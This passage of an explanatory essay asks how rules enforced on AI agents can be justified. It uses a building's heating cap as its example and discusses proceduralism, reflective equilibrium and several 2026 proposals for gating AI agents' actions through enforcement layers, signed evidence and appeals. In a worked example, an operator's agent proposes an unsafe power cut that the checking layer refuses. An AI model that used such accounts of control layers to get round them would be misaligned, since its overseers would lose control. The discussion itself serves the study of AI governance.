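Those two premises are almost enough for the conclusion. The third rules out an obvious way to avoid it, which is to add another layer that checks the rule. The residents could install a program that rejects any cap below 18°C. It would block the vote for 14°C, but somebody would still have to choose the 18°C minimum.

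To show that every rule is arbitrary, the argument would need the further premise that the chain of standards can never end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes two ways to avoid an endless chain: some beliefs may need no support from others, or beliefs may support one another. People who defend a particular rule usually rely on a version of one of these, or say that the problem doesn't matter in practice if the results are good.

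### Stopping at a fair procedure

Pure proceduralists hold that a fair democratic process makes its decisions legitimate, whatever those decisions are. They reason that people will always disagree about which outcomes are good, so no shared standard exists for judging them. On this view, the regress ends when the residents hold a fair vote.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities in AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It says that disagreement about how AI should behave is impossible to resolve, but notes that many institutions accept voting as a way to settle disputes. It also warns against "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for balancing opinions distract from who holds power over AI.

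A vote also needs a defined group of voters. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models how people affected by AI agents could share control of them, recommends shared control mainly where the community has clear membership and mistakes are reversible. The apartment building meets both conditions, but a general-purpose chatbot has no bounded community and might cause a catastrophe. Where harm would be irreversible, the paper gives the safety layer priority. That is a sensible precaution, but somebody still has to write the safety layer's rules, and the people affected lose their vote on the cases that matter most.

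Fair procedures are sometimes an exception to the premise that conformity doesn't show adequacy. If the building has one parking space and the software draws lots for it correctly, following the rule makes the result fair. John Rawls called this pure procedural justice. But a correct draw doesn't show that the residents should have used a lottery instead of giving the space to a neighbour who uses a wheelchair.

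Estlund argues that fairness alone cannot give a vote more authority than a coin toss, because a coin toss between 14°C and 21°C is also fair. Thomas Christiano replies that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. Estlund's own answer is that the procedure must tend to produce better decisions than chance, in a way that all qualified points of view can accept. Both answers introduce a further standard, so the third premise still stands. In practice, the regress can still end at that standard if nobody in the building seriously disputes it.

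Health care provides evidence of how such procedures work, because hospitals must ration treatment among people who disagree about what is fair. A common framework, accountability for reasonableness, assumes that people who can't agree on principles may still agree on a process, according to *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level*. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* lists its four conditions: decisions rest on reasons that fair-minded people consider relevant, the reasons are public, people can appeal, and someone enforces these conditions.

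*Setting healthcare priorities in hospitals*, a review of empirical studies, reports that every study that applied the framework found that the hospitals did not meet the relevance condition. Politics and personal relationships influenced decisions, and frontline staff and the public often had no part in them. Only 4 of 12 studies reported a formal way to appeal. In the other 8, dissatisfied staff went directly to the chief executive. A company that promises a fair process for its AI rules therefore needs to show that it follows that process.

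### Adjusting rules and judgements to each other

The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the method of reflective equilibrium for logic in 1955, according to encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*. People justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and justify the rule by showing that it fits the inferences they accept. Rawls applied the idea to ethics, where a person compares general principles with considered judgements about cases and revises either until they agree.

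The residents might start with the principle that every flat gets the same cap. Then they think of a flat with a premature baby, judge that it should be warmer, and add an exception for medical need. The revised principle may then change another judgement, for example that a resident who simply likes 24°C deserves an exception because they asked first. In the demanding version that Rawls favoured, they would also consider rival principles, the arguments for each, and relevant science, including how cold affects infants.

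This weakens the regress without refuting any of its premises. Testing the cap still requires a standard, but the standard can be a judgement that the residents later revise in light of other principles, so they don't need an unshakeable first principle. The residents have to make the revisions themselves, because the software only applies the version they settle on.

One objection is that the starting judgements may be worthless. If a person is confident that random killing is a duty, the method seems to accept that judgement as a starting point. Defenders reply that the person must test it against every relevant argument, and that no method can help someone who refuses to learn. Bias is a more practical worry. In one study, the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and expertise did not reduce the effect. Defenders say that people can take such findings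 into account when they revise their judgements. Tristram McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, goes further and argues that the method cannot do what people want a moral method to do.

Disagreement between people matters more for an enforced rule. Two conscientious residents can reach different equilibria, one favouring 19°C and the other 22°C, but the software can enforce only one setting. T. M. Scanlon suggests looking for the point where their reasoning diverged, which may resolve the dispute. If it doesn't, each may have a justified view but no right to impose it on the other. Some philosophers therefore bring the public into the process. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, for example, revised their theory of disadvantage in response to interviews with disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them. The developers of care-robot rules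 hoped for similarly wide participation but mostly consulted experts.

### Relying on good results

One reply to the regress is that it doesn't matter in practice, whether or not its premises are true. Most people who use a safety system never ask what ultimately justifies it. If Auto GCAS keeps saving pilots who would otherwise have hit the ground, that seems reason enough to keep it. On this view, people with very different moral theories agree that the pilot should live, so nobody has to trace the standard any further.

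That is convincing when the benefit is obvious and the people burdened by the rule also gain, but less so when some people lose. Jeremy Bentham thought that laws are legitimate if they contribute to citizens' happiness. Rawls and Jeremy Waldron object that such reasoning will persuade only those who stand to benefit. If the night cap cuts the building's gas bill by a tenth, the total saving will not persuade a resident whose poor circulation makes the cold painful.

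The record may also be biased. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, points out that wrongly permitted and wrongly refused commands leave different evidence. If a building's enforcement layer permits a command that overheats a room, sensors can measure the result. But a wrongly refused command never runs, so nobody can measure what would have happened. A strict rule can therefore look better than it is, because its logs show its successes but few of its mistakes.

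Ghoroghi suggests replaying refused commands on a more detailed model, using the actual weather and occupancy, and studying permitted commands that came close to the limit. This would help with prediction errors, but it would not show whether the limit was too strict, because that depends on how much discomfort is worth avoiding.

### Three proposals from 2026

Ghoroghi's main proposal is a constitution for the AI agents that run a building, with a simulation of the building checking every command. Ghoroghi argues that the ordinary engineering of safety filters doesn't settle who sets the constraints, on whose behalf, or what recourse there is when the filter errs. The constitution therefore makes some rules easy to change and entrenches others, meaning that changing them takes a more demanding procedure.

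In a worked example set in an office on a hot afternoon, the normal upper limit is 26°C, and the tenants' agent may raise it to 27°C in return for payment. An entrenched ceiling of 28°C protects occupants who took no part in the bargain. Changing that ceiling requires notice, the consent of every class of party, and human approval.

At 13:20 the electricity grid requests a cut of 120 kW between 14:00 and 16:00. The operator's agent offers 150 kW, because a bigger cut earns more. The simulation predicts a peak of 27.5°C, with a 1.2-degree error margin. The enforcement layer adds the margin and gets 28.7°C, which is above the entrenched ceiling, so it refuses the offer within four seconds and returns its reasons. The agent then proposes to cool the building beforehand and cut only 120 kW. This lowers the predicted peak to 26.7°C, or 27.9°C with the margin, and the layer accepts. If the operator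 thinks a refusal was wrong, it can appeal to an independent body, where people decide.

Ghoroghi chooses which rules to entrench with a test adapted from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. A rule belongs in the entrenched tier if the worst harm from letting the parties present change it, which usually falls on absent people, exceeds the worst harm from making it rigid. A payment schedule probably fails this test, but the 28°C ceiling probably passes, since an operator and a tenants' agent could otherwise agree to raise it and endanger a visitor with a heart condition.

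The test is useful, but somebody has to estimate both costs, and Ghoroghi calls the ceiling a political choice. The proposal also leaves open who pays when the layer makes a mistake, and how tenants can consent through agents they did not commission. An operator can be compensated later for a wrongful refusal, while an occupant suffers from the heat immediately. Ghoroghi therefore wants occupants protected in advance, with appeals as a supplement. Ghoroghi argues that even a fallible check is better than none, just as an imperfect court differs from no court. That seems right only if the check is tolerably fair, since people may be better off without a court that always sides with the landlord.

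Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, first excludes any use of AI that violates a minimum right, however well it performs otherwise, and then compares the remaining options on performance, cost and other criteria. Suppose the residents score each cap out of 10 for savings and for health. The 14°C cap gets 10 for savings and 2 for health, and the 21°C cap gets 5 and 6. Adding the scores favours 14°C, by 12 to 11. If 14°C violates a minimum right to health, Ahn's method excludes it before comparing savings.

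Each enforceable rule would specify the interest it protects, an approver and a route of appeal. The gate could also return "hold", which blocks any outside effect while someone obtains missing information. After a serious violation, the system would need an authorised person's approval to restart. Ahn also distinguishes obeying the law from being just, so completing a compliance checklist does not settle the question of justice.

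Ahn requires a legitimate authority to set each boundary but gives no general way to identify a legitimate authority. The line between discomfort and a rights violation is also unclear, since reasonable people could put it at 16°C or 18°C. Ahn has not built or tested the system.

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes controlling AI agents the way institutions control powerful people, by demanding evidence when they act. A doctor may reason freely about a patient, but needs a valid licence and must pass other checks to prescribe a controlled drug. An AI agent would likewise be unable to carry out a high-risk action by itself. It would declare the action, receive a unique identifier, and collect signed statements from independent sources. Each statement would be tied to that identifier and valid only for a short time. A central program would check the signatures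 and apply a fixed rule.

In one example, an agent may release software only if the tests pass and cover at least 80 percent of the code, two reviewers approve, and a security scan finds no serious flaws. The agent can't forge the reviewers' approval. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype.

The evidence can show that the tests cover 94 percent of the code, but not that 80 percent was the right minimum to require. Salfeld-Nebgen states that the model does not ensure that the policy is correct or that the right actions are classed as high-risk. A source can also sign a false statement, and an agent can meet every condition for a bad purpose, just as a doctor can write a formally valid prescription for someone who will sell the drug.

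### Waiting for a better rule

Demanding a full justification before enforcing any rule can lead to deaths. Suppose an AI system causes ten serious incidents a month. A crude rule available today would prevent six of them. A better rule, written with help from everyone affected, would prevent nine but take a year to prepare. By then, the crude rule would have prevented 72 incidents. If each rule stayed in force unchanged, the better one would not catch up until the end of the third year.

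*The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019) makes a related argument about American government agencies. It argues that strict procedures do less to secure legitimacy and protect against special interests than the lawyers who defend them assume, and may make both problems worse. A long consultation on an AI rule could similarly favour companies that can afford to attend every meeting. Some philosophers also ask whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate in an emergency, when the threat is enormous, the evidence about what to do is strong and the democratic process is failing to act.

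The case for acting early is strongest when harm is irreversible. Koch recommends runtime enforcement only if reviewing the action afterward would be too late and people can tolerate the intervention. A crude rule against deleting a hospital's only backup easily meets both conditions, but one about which patients may book appointments might not, because its mistakes could also do harm.

But the arithmetic holds only if a better rule eventually replaces the crude one, and enforcement can make this less likely. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that perfect enforcement by AI agents could obstruct legal reform. People sometimes change a bad law by breaking it openly, or by bringing a test case after someone else does. If software makes the violation impossible, reformers lose both options, and wrongful refusals leave them little evidence to use. The article also warns that enforcement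 can give great legal power to whoever controls the agents, including companies with a commercial interest in which laws the agents enforce. Whoever controls a temporary rule may keep it in place if they benefit from it.

Neglect can have the same effect as self-interest. Citigroup, for example, loosened a trading control and then failed to review it. An expiry date can force a review, but it would be reckless to let the ban on deleting backups lapse because a review was missed. For rules like that, it is safer to require a review while keeping the block in place.

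How much justification a rule needs before it is enforced should therefore depend on how much harm a wrong refusal could do and how hard the rule would be to change. The residents could reasonably switch on the 21°C cap tonight after a short meeting if it expires in spring and someone can grant an exception by phone. The ten-year version should require much more justification, even though the software would enforce the same temperature.
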